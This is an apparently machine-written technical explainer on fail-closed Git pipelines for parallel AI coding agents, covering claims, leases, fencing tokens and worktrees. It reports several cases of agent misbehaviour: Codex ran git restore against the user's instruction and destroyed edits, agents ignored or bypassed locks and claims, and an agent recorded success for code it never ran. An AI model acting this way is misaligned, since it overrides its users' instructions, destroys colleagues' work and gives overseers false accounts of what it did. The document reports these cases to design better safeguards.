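# Fail-closed design for AI agents that write to shared repositories: locks, frozen trees and protected remotes

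## What it means for a repository to refuse by default

A fail-closed system allows an operation only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. If a check fails, cannot run or gives no clear answer, the system refuses. In a code repository, which holds the files and history that a software project's members share, the operation is a write to the version that everyone else builds on. The repository rejects the change unless the required checks have clearly passed.

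Software teams had reasons to work this way long before AI agents arrived, and agents have added more. An agent here is a program built around a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own until it finishes a task. Dozens of agents can work in one repository at once, alongside people, and any of them can overwrite what another has just done. Most of the damage is likely to be accidental. An agent might act on information that is two minutes out of date, or delete files that look like leftovers but are a colleague's work from that morning. A fail-closed pipeline puts checks between the agent and the shared version, which also delays many good changes.

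### The parts of Git that matter

Most of these repositories use Git, a version control system. Its basic unit is the *commit*, a snapshot of all the project's files at one moment, with an author, a message and a pointer to its parent, the commit directly before it. Following the parents backwards gives the project's history. According to Git's introductory guide, Git names everything it stores by its checksum, a string of 40 characters, so nobody can alter a commit without changing its name.

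An agent edits files in the *working tree*, the copy of one version of the project that Git has placed on disk. It then copies the changes it wants to keep into the *index*, or staging area, which lists what the next commit will contain. Committing turns the contents of the index into a permanent snapshot. Git protects committed work well but does little to protect uncommitted work. tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree*, an engineering blog post from July 2026, describes how OpenAI's Codex extension ran Git's restore command on several files, although the user had told it never to touch Git, and wiped out edits that existed nowhere else.

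A *branch* is a movable pointer to a single commit. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* describes it as a small file that holds the commit's 40-character name and a newline, so creating a branch means writing 41 bytes. Each new commit moves the pointer forward. Earlier commits count as part of the branch only because Git can reach them by walking back through the parents. If someone points the branch at another commit, its history changes, and anyone who relied on the old history gets no warning.

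A *clone* is a copy of a repository with its whole history, and each agent normally has at least one. The *remote* is the copy on the server that all the clones exchange work with. An agent *fetches* to learn what the remote now holds, and *pushes* to send its commits there and move a remote branch. If others have moved the branch in the meantime, the agent has to combine its work with theirs. It can merge, which creates a commit with two parents, or *rebase*, which Git's glossary defines as reapplying a series of changes on a different base. A rebase produces new commits with new names, even where the edits are the same. A *force push* moves the remote branch without the usual requirement that the new history contain the old.

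The working tree is private to one clone, but engineers also use *tree* on its own for the shared branch that everyone builds on, usually main.

### A push is a compare-and-swap

A branch is a single value, so pushing to it is a write to a shared variable. The standard tool for such writes is a *compare-and-swap*, an update that succeeds only if the current value is the one the writer expected, and Git's push works this way. According to Git's protocol manual, the server first lists its branches and the commit each one points to. The client answers with the old value, the new value and the name of the branch. Once the server has received and unpacked the data, it confirms that the branch still has the old value before it writes the new one.

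An example in Git's manual for the push command shows what refusing by default does and does not protect. Two agents clone the project while main points at commit X. The first agent builds commit A on top of X, and the second builds commit B, also on top of X.

| Attempt | main on the server | Old value sent | New value sent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent pushes A | X | X | A | main moves to A |
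| Second agent pushes B, having read main just before A landed | A | X | B | The server refuses, because main is no longer X |
| Second agent pushes B, having read main after A landed | A | none | none | The agent's own Git refuses, because B does not contain A |
| Second agent force-pushes B | A | A | B | main moves to B, and A drops out of its history |
| Second agent rebases B onto A, making D, and pushes D | A | A | D | main moves to D, which contains both changes |

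The server's comparison catches a collision within the few seconds of the push. The *fast-forward* requirement catches the far more common case of an agent that started work an hour ago. It requires the commit that main points to now to be an ancestor of the commit that will replace it, so the update cannot lose history. In the third attempt, Git applies this rule on the agent's side, before it sends anything.

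A force push turns off the fast-forward rule, but the server still compares the branch's current value with the old value the client sends. This comparison gives little protection because the client sends whatever value the server reported a moment earlier. The server reports A, the client sends back A as the expected value, the two match, and main moves to B. Commit A remains in the first agent's clone, and on the server until routine cleanup removes commits that no branch can reach, but anyone who clones the project afterwards won't get the first agent's work.

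Git can run the same test inside a single repository. According to its manual, a caller of `git update-ref`, the low-level command for updating pointers, can supply the old value it expects a pointer to hold. When one transaction covers several pointers, Git must lock all of them and find every expected value in place; otherwise it changes none. The lock prevents other writers from changing a pointer between the comparison and the write.

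### Safe, unsafe and unknown

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, was *fail-safe defaults*, meaning that a system should refuse access unless its rules permit it. They argued that when a designer makes a mistake in a rule that grants permission, the system tends to refuse access and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

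The argument for refusing by default originally concerned unauthorized users, but it also applies to an agent that breaks main, even though that agent usually has permission to push. The argument depends on which errors people notice. When a pipeline wrongly refuses a change, the agent gets stuck and its annoyed owner finds out within minutes, whereas a bad commit that gets through can go unnoticed while other agents start building on it.

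*Fail-closed* means refusing an operation when a check fails, cannot run or gives no clear answer. *Fail-open* means allowing it in those cases. A check has three possible outcomes: safe, unsafe and unknown. Any sensible pipeline allows safe changes and refuses unsafe ones, so the two designs differ in how they treat the unknown outcome, which people tend to overlook.

Two scripts that guard a push can behave identically as long as the test runner works. One pushes unless the test report contains a failure, and the other pushes only if the report records that all tests passed. If the test runner runs out of memory and leaves an empty report, the first script pushes because it finds no failures, while the second stops because it finds no record that the tests passed. The first script therefore fails open, although its author probably never decided that it should.

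An unknown result can come from a timeout, expired credentials or a change in output format. It can also look like a valid result. GitHub reported that on April 27, 2026, an overloaded search system stopped returning results, and the parts of its website that depended on search displayed none. GitHub's APIs kept working, so a script that used them would have been unaffected. But a page that shows no open issues because search is down looks the same as one that shows none because there are none. A fail-closed check needs a way to tell the two apart, such as requiring a signal that the query ran to completion.

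Git refuses some changes by default and allows others. It refuses any update to an existing branch that isn't a fast-forward, but it allows a push to create or delete a branch unless some configuration or script forbids it. *Hooks* are optional scripts that Git runs at certain points and that can abort a command. They fail open when they are missing, because the command proceeds if nobody has installed the script.

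A repository that refuses by default can still accept an unsafe change. It blocks changes that lack evidence of safety, but it doesn't protect against a verdict of "safe" based on wrong evidence. Tests miss faults, and the software that applies the verdicts has faults too, as when GitHub's merge queue undid already merged changes in April 2026.

### The gap between the check and the act

Evidence can also go out of date. A *check-then-act race* is a fault in which the state changes between a check and the action that relies on it. Suppose an agent wants to tidy up a branch it published earlier. At 10:00 it fetches the branch, finds only its own commits and concludes that it can safely rewrite them. At 10:02 a colleague pushes a fix to the branch. The agent's conclusion was correct at 10:00, but it is out of date by 10:03, when the agent force-pushes the tidied version and removes the fix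 from the branch.

Checking again at 10:02:59 would make the race rarer without removing it. The reliable cure is to make the check part of the write, on the machine that holds the state. For this case Git offers a variant of the force push, `--force-with-lease`, in which the agent states the commit it expects the remote branch to point at. The agent names the commit it saw at 10:00, the server finds the colleague's fix there instead, and the push fails. (Git's "lease" is only an expected value. It has no expiry date and reserves nothing.)

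The expected value has to be the one the agent saw when it checked the branch. If the agent gives the option without naming a commit, Git takes the expected value from the clone's own record of the remote branch, which any fetch updates. According to Git's manual, a background process that fetches regularly easily defeats the protection. If the colleague's fix arrives in the record at 10:02, the expected value matches at 10:03 even though the agent never looked at the fix. Editors and agent tools often fetch in the background, so an automated pipeline should always name the commit.

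A compare-and-swap also protects only the value it compares. An agent might read on a status page that main is open for changes, and a maintainer might then freeze main five seconds before the agent pushes. The freeze doesn't move the branch pointer, so the comparison succeeds and the change lands in a frozen tree. To prevent that, the server itself has to check for a freeze while it handles the push. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a related warning, advising suspicion of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check.

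Test results go out of date in the same way. In the three-commit example, the second agent may have tested B thoroughly, but it finally pushes D, an untested commit that makes the same edit on top of A. The first agent may have renamed a function that the second agent's code calls. If the two edits touch different lines, Git will combine them without reporting a conflict, and the result will not run.

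### When the writers are agents

People cause all of these accidents too. Agents change how often the conditions for them arise, and who is around to stop them.

Writes to shared repositories have increased a great deal. GitHub wrote in April 2026 that it had started work in October 2025 on a plan for 10 times its existing capacity, and that by February 2026 it saw a need to design for 30 times. It attributed this mainly to a sharp acceleration in agent-based development since the second half of December 2025. Its graphs, which appear to be monthly, peak at 90 million merged pull requests (proposals to merge a branch) and 1.4 billion commits. GitHub published this account while apologizing for outages and did not say how many of the commits agents wrote, so the account is better evidence of the trend than of agents' exact share. When a single repository has more writers, its tree changes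 more often while a check is running, so more checks return verdicts about a state that is already out of date.

Heavier load also leaves more checks without a result. GitHub says a single pull request can involve Git storage, the check for whether the branches merge cleanly, branch protection, permissions, search, background jobs and several databases, and that one slow component can affect several features at once. A check may have to wait for any of these and get no response. A pipeline that allows writes when a check times out is therefore most permissive when the system is busiest.

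When an agent sees an unfamiliar error, it usually tries again, or tries something slightly different, within seconds, where a person would often stop to think. GitHub lists retries among the things that amplify traffic under strain, and they can also discard other people's work. Git may report the result of a push as "remote failure", which means that the server did not report success, perhaps because the connection broke. The branch may or may not have moved. If the agent's commit did land and a colleague has since built on it, a second ordinary push fails because the remote branch is now ahead of the agent's copy. If the agent then adds `--force`, it moves the branch back and discards the colleague's commit. After a "remote failure", the agent should fetch and check the branch. A pipeline can enforce this by treating the outcome as unknown and refusing further pushes until the agent has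 done so.

Agents often run with nobody watching the screen. tianpan.co describes two agents on one machine that both try to start a test server on the same port. The second agent's server may fail to start, in which case its checks reach the first agent's server and get replies that look healthy. A person would probably notice the wrong page on the screen, but the agent records a success for code it never ran. The same post cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which over 91% of the visible resolutions of misaligned behavior needed the developer to notice and push back. That figure is taken from the post, not from the study itself, and covers sessions with a developer present to object. It gives some idea of how much informal checking is lost when agents run overnight, and the pipeline has to do whatever part of that checking the team still wants.

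### A running example

To compare designs, suppose that 20 agents submit a total of 60 changes an hour to one tree, and that 2% of the changes are faulty. Suppose also that validation (running the test suite or other program that decides whether a change gets in) takes 10 minutes. These numbers are illustrative.

A change arrives every minute on average, so about ten others arrive while the validator checks each one. If the validator had to test changes one at a time, each on the exact commit it would land on, the tree could accept at most six an hour, a tenth of what the agents produce. The 2% of changes that are faulty come to 1.2 an hour, or about 29 in a day of continuous running.

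If the validator goes down for an hour, all 60 verdicts are unknown. A fail-open pipeline admits every change. If faults occur independently, the chance that at least one faulty change gets in is 1 − 0.98^60, about 70%, and every agent that starts work afterwards may start from a broken tree. A fail-closed pipeline blocks the one or two bad changes along with 58 or 59 good ones, and when the validator returns, there is an hour's backlog on top of the normal flow. Which is worse depends on how hard a broken tree is to repair and how fast the backlog clears, and both depend on where in the pipeline the refusal happens.

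A pipeline can refuse an agent's claim on a task that another agent already holds, and it can refuse to continue when a pre-flight check finds the local repository in a doubtful state. It can also refuse when the remote receives the push, when the validator returns its verdict, when a batch of changes fails its joint test, when the tree is frozen, and when the finished result is due for publication.

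## Dividing the work: claims, leases and locks between agents

A pipeline wastes the least work when it refuses a change before an agent has written it. An agent that finds its task already taken loses a few seconds if it finds out before starting, but the whole task if it finds out at merge time. In the running example, where each of 20 agents submits three changes an hour, that is about 20 minutes of work. Agents can make the earlier refusal possible by recording *claims*. A claim is an agent's recorded right to work on a task, a file or a region of a file.

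Collisions between agents are common. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) cites AgenticFlict, a dataset of more than 142,000 pull requests by AI agents, in which 27.67% of more than 107,000 simulated merges produced a conflict. The rate may be higher when the changes come from different agents. *Claim Plane and Pre-Write Admission Control*, a blog article about a 2026 research design, cites another dataset in which the rate for different agents was 41.7%, roughly double the rate for pull requests by the same agent. Both figures count only conflicts that Git can detect, so they leave out cases where two agents fix the same bug in different files or where edits merge cleanly but break the program.

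### A claim file pushed to Git

The simplest kind of claim is a text file in the repository. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code) over two weeks. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing, and produced 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux kernel. Each agent worked in its own clone and pushed to one shared repository. No agent was in charge, and they divided the work as follows:

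1. An agent chooses a task and writes a file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, into a folder called `current_tasks`.
2. It commits the file and pushes. If another agent has pushed in the meantime, the push fails, and the agent fetches the new state and looks in the folder again.
3. If someone else's file for the same task is now there, the agent picks a different task. Otherwise it repeats the push.
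4. When it has finished, it merges the other agents' changes into its own, pushes the result and removes its claim file.

The push is a compare-and-swap, so if two agents try to create the same claim file, the second push fails. Both agents can still end up working on the task if all claim files have the same contents, such as the word "claimed". If agent A pushes first, agent B's push fails, and B rebases onto the new main. Git finds an identical change there and drops B's commit. B's next push then succeeds because it has nothing to send, and a script that takes a successful push as proof of a claim lets B start the task too. To avoid this, each agent should write its own name and a random number into the file, and treat the task as its own only after reading the file back from the remote and finding that entry.

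A claim on main also competes with every other push to main, including claims on unrelated tasks. If each task has its own pointer, a claim competes only with other claims on the same task. To claim a task, the agent pushes a new pointer, such as `refs/claims/parser`, on the condition that no pointer with that name exists. `--force-with-lease` can express this condition with an empty expected value.

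If the agent crashes, its file remains and the task stays taken until someone deletes the file. Carlini doesn't describe any rule for this. He mentions an agent that accidentally killed the loop it was running in, and any claim it held at that moment would have stayed in place.

A claim file also reserves only a name. Claim files worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, a single giant task, Carlini found that every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. He got them working in parallel again by changing the task. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler, so the agents hit different bugs.

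### Exclusive locks

Only one agent at a time can hold an *exclusive lock*, and the others have to wait. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the software company Cursor tried this with a shared coordination file. Each agent was supposed to take the lock, read what the others were doing, write down its own task and release the lock.

With locking, twenty agents slowed to the effective throughput of two or three, and *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account by Lin, gives the figure as one to three. Agents spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, some failed while holding it, and some tried to take a lock they already had. Others updated the file without taking the lock. Further prompting didn't help.

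One lock can limit the whole system's throughput because only one agent can hold it at a time. If a task takes time T and the agent holds the lock for time h of it, then any number of agents can do at most the work of T/h agents that never wait. A throughput of two or three agents would result if each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time, but Lin gives no holding times, so this is only a guess at the cause. For a 20-minute task with the lock held for five seconds, the limit is 240 agents.

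The lock should cover only the update to the record of claims. An agent that takes a lock and then thinks about what to do may hold it for minutes. It is safer to give the agent a single tool for claiming a task, and have ordinary code behind that tool take the lock, check the record, write the claim and release the lock. Because the code performs these steps, the model can't forget one. The record should also be stored where agents can't edit it directly, because a lock doesn't stop a writer that ignores it.

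Cursor's experience is useful evidence of how agents misuse locks but weaker evidence of the size of the slowdown, because Lin was reporting on his own company's system without a controlled comparison. Carlini's account of his project at Anthropic has the same limits.

An operating system can release a lock when the process holding it crashes, but this doesn't help if the process hangs or the holder is on another machine. A lock stored as a file or a database entry remains after its holder crashes, and all the other agents wait. Git's own lock files have the same weakness.

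### Leases, and the agent that comes back late

A *lease* is a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. An agent requests a task from a lease service, a program that records each claim's holder and expiry time. The agent renews the lease while it works and releases it when it finishes. If the lease expires, any other agent may take over the task. The takeover also has to be a compare-and-swap, so that only one of several waiting agents succeeds.

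With a 10-minute lease and a renewal every three minutes, a crashed agent blocks its task for another seven to ten minutes, depending on how recently it renewed. A shorter lease frees the task sooner, but a healthy agent can lose its claim if the network is slow.

The program that runs an agent should renew the agent's lease, because models are bad at keeping time. Carlini found that Claude would spend hours running tests if left alone. But if the program renews on a timer alone, an agent stuck in a loop keeps its lease forever. Renewals should therefore depend on some sign of progress, or stop after a maximum total time.

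Expiry handles agents that stop permanently, but not agents that stall and then resume. In this example, the two agents write to shared storage that accepts any write. The last two columns matter only once the tokens are introduced.

| Time | Event | Lease | Token | Highest token the storage has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A takes the lease on the parser | A, until 10:10 | 41 | 40 |
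| 10:03 | A renews | A, until 10:13 | 41 | 40 |
| 10:06 | A renews again | A, until 10:16 | 41 | 40 |
| 10:07 | A checks that its lease is valid, then its machine freezes just before it writes | A, until 10:16 | 41 | 40 |
| 10:16 | The lease expires | none | none | 40 |
| 10:17 | Agent B takes the lease and starts renewing it | B | 42 | 40 |
| 10:21 | B writes its new parser | B | 42 | 42 |
| 10:24 | A's machine recovers, and A's write goes out | B | 42 | 42 |

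Without tokens, A's write at 10:24 replaces B's parser with one based on the file as it was before 10:07. A checked its lease immediately before writing, and the lease was valid. This is a check-then-act race, so another check wouldn't remove it. The lease service recorded B as the holder at 10:17, but the storage, which receives the write, had no record of that.

The remedy is a *fencing token*, an idea popularized by the distributed systems researcher Martin Kleppmann. The lease service issues a number with each new lease, always higher than the last. The agent attaches this token to every write, and the storage rejects any write whose token is lower than the highest it has accepted. When A's write arrives at 10:24 with token 41, the storage rejects it because it has already accepted 42. This check doesn't depend on the time or on whether A is still running.

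The basic scheme doesn't block A's writes until B has written something. If A had recovered at 10:18, before B's first write, the storage would still have had 40 as its highest number and would have accepted A's write. B might then have kept working from the version of the file it read at 10:17. To prevent this, B should register its token with the storage as soon as it gets the lease, before it reads anything.

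Git doesn't have fencing tokens. It rejects A's late push if B has already moved the branch, but the usual response is to fetch, rebase and push again, which puts A's duplicate parser on top of B's. An *atomic push*, which updates several pointers or none of them, can serve the same purpose as a token if each claim has its own pointer. The agent pushes its change to main together with the deletion of its claim pointer, and states the value it last wrote to that pointer. If B has taken over the claim, the value is different and Git rejects both updates. This only works if every agent pushes this way, so the remote has to enforce it.

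Leases can still allow agents to repeat work even when none of them stalls. Once an agent finishes a task and releases the lease, another agent can take the lease and do the task again. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) measured this with grite, a task tracker he built that keeps its records and leases inside Git. He ran 32 simulated agents under three arrangements. In the first they chose tasks freely, in the second they had to take a lease before starting, and in the third they also checked a shared record of completed tasks.

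| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Distinct tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Leases alone barely reduced the repeated work. In a separate run with more contention, agents that had only leases repeated finished tasks 180 times, compared with 36 times for agents with no coordination. The agents were short scripts working on abstract tasks, without a language model, so the percentages are weak evidence about real projects. But any kind of agent can repeat a finished task if the claim record only has "free" and "taken" states, so the record also needs a "done" state. In Carlini's project, the tests could provide that state, since a test that passes is no longer a task.

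### Optimistic concurrency

*Optimistic concurrency* lets agents work without reserving anything and find out when they submit whether another write came first. An agent records the version of whatever it reads and submits its result as a compare-and-swap on that version, as a Git push does for a whole branch. If the write fails, the agent reads the new state and adapts its work or starts over.

A crash is harmless here. The agent holds nothing, so nobody waits for it, and the only loss is its own unfinished work.

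The drawback is wasted effort, and the amount depends heavily on how much each version number covers. In the running example, the other 19 agents land about 19 changes while one agent works on a 20-minute task. If one version number covers the whole tree, nearly every first attempt fails. If each file has its own version number instead, and every change touches one file chosen uniformly at random from 200, the chance that another agent has changed the same file is 1 − (199/200)^19, or about 9%. If the work is concentrated in 20 busy files, the chance rises to 62%.

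Cursor replaced its locks with optimistic concurrency for the coordination file. Lin calls the result simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, and Cursor's next designs split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. In the final version, the workers don't communicate with each other. Hundreds of them pushed to one branch with what Lin describes as minimal conflicts. Cursor also made many other changes, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from handing out tasks centrally.

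Per-file version checks also miss changes to files that the agent only read. If someone else renames a function in one of those files, the check still passes because the version of the file the agent is writing hasn't changed.

### Planning and admission before the first edit

When agents know in advance what they will change, they can declare it, and a program can compare the declarations before any work starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tests a planner that does this. Each task comes with a list of the files it will write and the interfaces it relies on. The planner puts tasks with overlapping files into separate batches and merges a task that changes an interface before the tasks that use it.

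Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this planner with two alternatives, one with no coordination and one that warns an agent when a teammate touches something relevant to its work. Across nine scripted scenarios, the combined work merged cleanly and passed its checks in one scenario without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with planning. The warnings worked when tasks ran one after another, but came too late when tasks ran at the same time.

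Muku then tested live agents on a conflict that Git can't detect. One agent changes an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another writes code that adds up the old field. Git merges the two files without reporting a conflict, but the totals are wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a working result in all 15 runs with the plan. It never did so without coordination or with only a warning. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 3 of 5 runs with the plan.

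This result is weaker evidence for planning than it looks. The plan specified exactly what the new field would be, while the warning indicated only that a teammate might be editing something. An equally detailed warning might have worked much better, even if it came late. Muku also wrote the lists of files and interfaces by hand, and a real pipeline would need a source for them.

*Admission control* works with declarations too, but it decides on each one as it arrives. *Claim Plane and Pre-Write Admission Control* describes a design that Nikolaev published in July 2026 in *Claim Plane*:

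1. Before it edits anything, the agent names the commit it is working from, the files, line ranges or functions it will change, and other files that it might have to change.
2. A control program compares this with every active declaration. It admits the agent if nothing overlaps, makes it wait if there is an overlap, and rejects it if it can't tell. Each declaration gets a number higher than the last, which puts them all in order.
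3. Files that the agent only might need stay free for others. When the agent first tries to write to one, the control program checks again and either extends the claim or blocks the agent.
4. The agent submits its verified patch, and the control program releases the claim.

Nikolaev tested it on only six pairs of agents. When the agents declared everything at the start, all six pairs finished without a conflict, taking turns where they had to. When they could extend their claims along the way, three pairs worked in parallel, but there were two failures in which an agent tried to write to a file it hadn't declared. Agents often don't know what a bug fix will involve until they have looked at the code, so declaring files in advance is likely to be the weak point of any such system.

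Huang's ATM goes further and doesn't let agents make the final write. Agents submit proposed edits to a broker, a program that decides what may proceed, and a separate program called the steward applies the edits the broker admits. The broker divides files into *atoms*, small units such as a function or one record in a data file. A proposal must pass seven gates.

| Gate | What ATM checks | If the answer is bad or unclear | Huang's assessment of the gate |
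|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Do two edits target the same atom? | Block | Validated |
| Shared surface | Do they touch the same registry, generated file or other shared item? | Block or queue | Validated |
| Reads and writes | Does one edit change what another relies on? | Queue or review | Core validated, part unfinished |
| Range | Can ATM separate two edits to the same file? | Divide more finely or block | Partial |
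| Format | Do they change separate keys in a format that ATM can merge reliably? | Block or queue | Partial |
| Base version | Is the file still as it was at admission? | Don't apply; plan again | Refusal validated, automatic replanning a prototype |
| File lock | Is there too little evidence for anything but a lock on the whole file? | Refuse | Validated |

The base-version gate is a compare-and-swap at the moment of writing, so it can catch earlier mistakes. In one real collision that Huang reports, the broker had admitted two edits as safe to run in parallel, and only the gate stopped them.

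ATM gave the expected answer in all 42 comparisons that Huang derived from 20 scenarios of his own. An outside project used ATM for three weeks on 37 tasks and had no admission error that it couldn't recover from. These results show that the design can work, but not how often it would be wrong on unfamiliar code or whether it beats a simpler system. They also cover only agents that share one working tree or one service. Agents with separate clones, the normal arrangement in this pipeline, still depend on Git and the remote to settle their conflicts.

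With admission control, if an agent crashes after submitting its edit, the steward can still apply the edit. If the agent crashes while holding an admitted claim, the claim blocks other agents just as a lock would, so its entry in the register needs an expiry time and a token like any other lease. If the broker goes down, a fail-closed system has to stop all shared writes until the broker is back.

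### Agents that ignore claims

Grite's leases are *advisory*, so the system records who holds what but doesn't stop anyone else from writing. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a series of experiments in a shared workspace for coding agents, also called AgentRoom, where file claims are advisory too. The workspace merges simultaneous edits character by character so that none are lost, and agents claim files through a tool that returns an error if someone else has the file.

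That error seems to matter. All seven runs with the claim tool succeeded, but one of two runs failed when the agents announced their claims as chat messages instead. In the failed run, both agents announced at the same moment and neither noticed. The samples are tiny, but it makes sense that an agent would respond more reliably to an error than to a message it has to read and interpret.

On a task to build a financial ledger, two agents with claims scored 0.669 out of 1 on average, against 0.544 for a single agent. Two agents that worked separately, with the later version of each file replacing the earlier one, scored 0.456, worse than one agent alone. Scores were lower with more than two agents, even with claims, at 0.553 for three and 0.489 for four. A language model did the scoring, and most of the groups had between 6 and 35 runs.

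Agents also wrote to files that nobody had claimed, which made up an average of 11% of the changed files across 65 runs. The runs where this happened scored slightly higher, 0.67 against 0.58. Cho and Lee think these writes often unblocked the team. In one log, an agent saw that a teammate had claimed a file more than five minutes earlier but still hadn't created it, so the agent wrote it. In another, an agent fixed one line in a teammate's file that was breaking the tests, and apologized.

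This is a reasonable objection to strict claims, since blocking those writes would have left the agents stuck. But the evidence is only a correlation from a ten-minute experiment in a workspace where everyone could see everyone else's edits. In the case of the missing file, nothing would have stopped the slow teammate from finishing its own version and writing it later. A lease with a fencing token makes the same rescue safe, because the helper takes over once the lease has expired and the storage rejects the original holder's late write. If the file needs only a one-line fix and the holder is still working on it, the helper can send the holder a patch.

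### Choosing the size of a claim

Large claims are easy to check but keep other agents out, and small ones let more agents work but can miss the connections between them. Cho and Lee give a formula for how often agents would collide without any claims. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is

1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If two agents each pick one of five files at random, the chance that they pick the same one is 20%. With 20 agents and 200 files, the chance that at least two pick the same file is about 63%. Real agents collide more often than this because they tend to pick the same obvious next problem. Claims on whole files would prevent these collisions and, with one file per agent, leave 180 files free. If each claim covered a folder of ten files, there would be only 20 folders for the 20 agents, so an agent that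 needed two would force another to wait.

A file is therefore a good default unit to claim. Claims on tasks also help, because they stop two agents from solving the same problem in different places, but the kernel episode shows that they don't protect the code. Claims on regions within a file make sense only for a few busy files, and they require a tool that understands the file's structure. Huang warns against treating two edits as independent just because their line numbers don't overlap, since they may still share a registry entry, or one may depend on the other. Items that many tasks touch, such as a project's configuration or dependency list, should have their own claims, which agents should hold as briefly as possible.

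Agents that need several claims can block each other. If one holds `auth.rs` and needs `utils.rs` while another holds `utils.rs` and needs `auth.rs`, neither can continue, and if both keep renewing, neither lease will expire. The pipeline can prevent this by making agents request all their claims at once, or always in alphabetical order. With alphabetical order, an agent that finds it needs an earlier file has to release what it holds and ask again.

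Some overlaps will remain that no program can classify as safe or conflicting. Lin writes that Cursor accepts some turbulence when agents touch the same code and lets them sort it out, in exchange for a simpler and faster system. A fail-closed pipeline has to treat these overlaps as conflicts, though it can first compare the edits more finely, for example by function instead of by file. If that doesn't settle whether they conflict, the later agent waits until the earlier one has finished and then checks its plan against the result.

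When Huang's broker refuses a write, it keeps the proposed patch and the reason for the block, so the agent can reapply the patch to the new version of the file instead of paying for a model to generate it again. Huang concedes that he has no proof that every proposal is eventually accepted. In a busy file, a cautious broker could repeatedly refuse the same agent while accepting newer proposals. The pipeline should count the refusals for each proposal and, after a few, reserve the file for the agent that made it or pass the decision to a person.

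## Checks before each write: lock files and unfinished Git operations

A repository may not be ready for a write even when the agent has a valid claim. An earlier run may have crashed halfway through a rebase, or another agent may have just switched the branch. A *pre-flight check* tests the repository's state just before a write, and the write starts only if the check passes. These checks run on the agent's own machine, so a refusal takes seconds and uses no server or validator time.

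### Worktrees and clones

No check fully prevents agents that share one directory from interfering with each other. *Multi-Agent Coordination in a Shared Working Tree* (Victor, 2026) describes running up to five agents this way. On March 21, 2026, one agent was converting more than 50 files when another switched branches to compare old and new versions. The first agent got no error and kept writing, now on the wrong branch, and Victor noticed only when the finished output made no sense.

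He also lost many hours of uncommitted work the day before and blames another agent's `git checkout`. That explanation is doubtful, because a plain checkout either keeps uncommitted edits or refuses to switch branches. A forced checkout or a cleanup command could have destroyed them. Either way, the agents needed separate directories.

The `git worktree add` command creates a *linked worktree*, an extra working tree attached to an existing repository. According to Git's worktree manual, the parts each worktree has to itself include *HEAD*, the pointer that records which branch or commit is checked out.

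| | Linked worktree | Separate clone |
|---|---|---|
| Files on disk | Own | Own |
| Index, HEAD and unfinished operations | Own | Own |
| Branches, tags and stashes | Shared | Own |
| Stored commits and file contents | Shared | Own |
| Configuration and hooks | Shared by default | Own |
| Where agents' work meets | In the shared repository and on the remote | Only on the remote |

All worktrees share one list of *stashes*, which are sets of uncommitted edits that Git has put aside, so an agent that restores the latest stash may get a colleague's edits. Git refuses to check out a branch that another worktree is using unless the agent adds `--force`, but `git update-ref` can still move that branch. The other worktree's index then describes the old commit, so the next ordinary commit there undoes whatever the new commits added.

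Even creating worktrees can cause a collision when several `git worktree add -b` commands run at once, as Thalheim describes in *config*, a change to Git's code. Each command has to write to the shared configuration file. Before the change, the write failed immediately if the file was locked, but the command still reported success, and the new branch lost the setting that links it to its remote branch. Thalheim's change makes Git retry for a second by default. A pipeline that has to support older versions of Git should create worktrees one at a time and read the setting back afterwards.

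A full clone avoids all of this but needs more disk space and takes longer to create. Worktrees are enough for most agents on a single machine. Clones are better for agents that change configuration or run maintenance commands. They are also better for repositories with submodules (repositories nested inside others), because worktree support for submodules is incomplete, according to Git's manual.

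An agent can also leave its worktree by accident, since `git -C` or `cd` takes it to another directory. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, guards against this. Claude Code blocks file edits in the main working tree and Git commands that point there. It also blocks a shell command if it can't verify from the command's text that any Git operation will stay inside the worktree, and tells the model how to rewrite the command, for example as several plain ones. This check fails closed, but for commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, Claude Code checks only the directory they run in.

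Claude Code fails open elsewhere. Before it creates a worktree, it may try to fetch the remote's main branch, but if the fetch fails, it uses the copy it already has, so the agent may start from old code. This is usually tolerable because the remote will reject a push that doesn't contain the latest commits, but the agent may waste its work.

### How Git locks a file

Git uses *lock files* to stop two processes from changing the same file at once. To change the index, a Git command goes through three steps:

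1. It creates a file called `index.lock`, using a system call that fails if the file already exists. Only one process can succeed.
2. It writes the complete new index into that file.
3. It renames the file to `index`. The rename replaces the old index and releases the lock in a single step.

According to Git's notes on its lock code, the lock blocks only other writers. A process that reads the index while the lock is held gets either the old version or the new one, provided the file system renames files atomically. If the command aborts before the third step, it deletes the lock file and leaves the old index in place.

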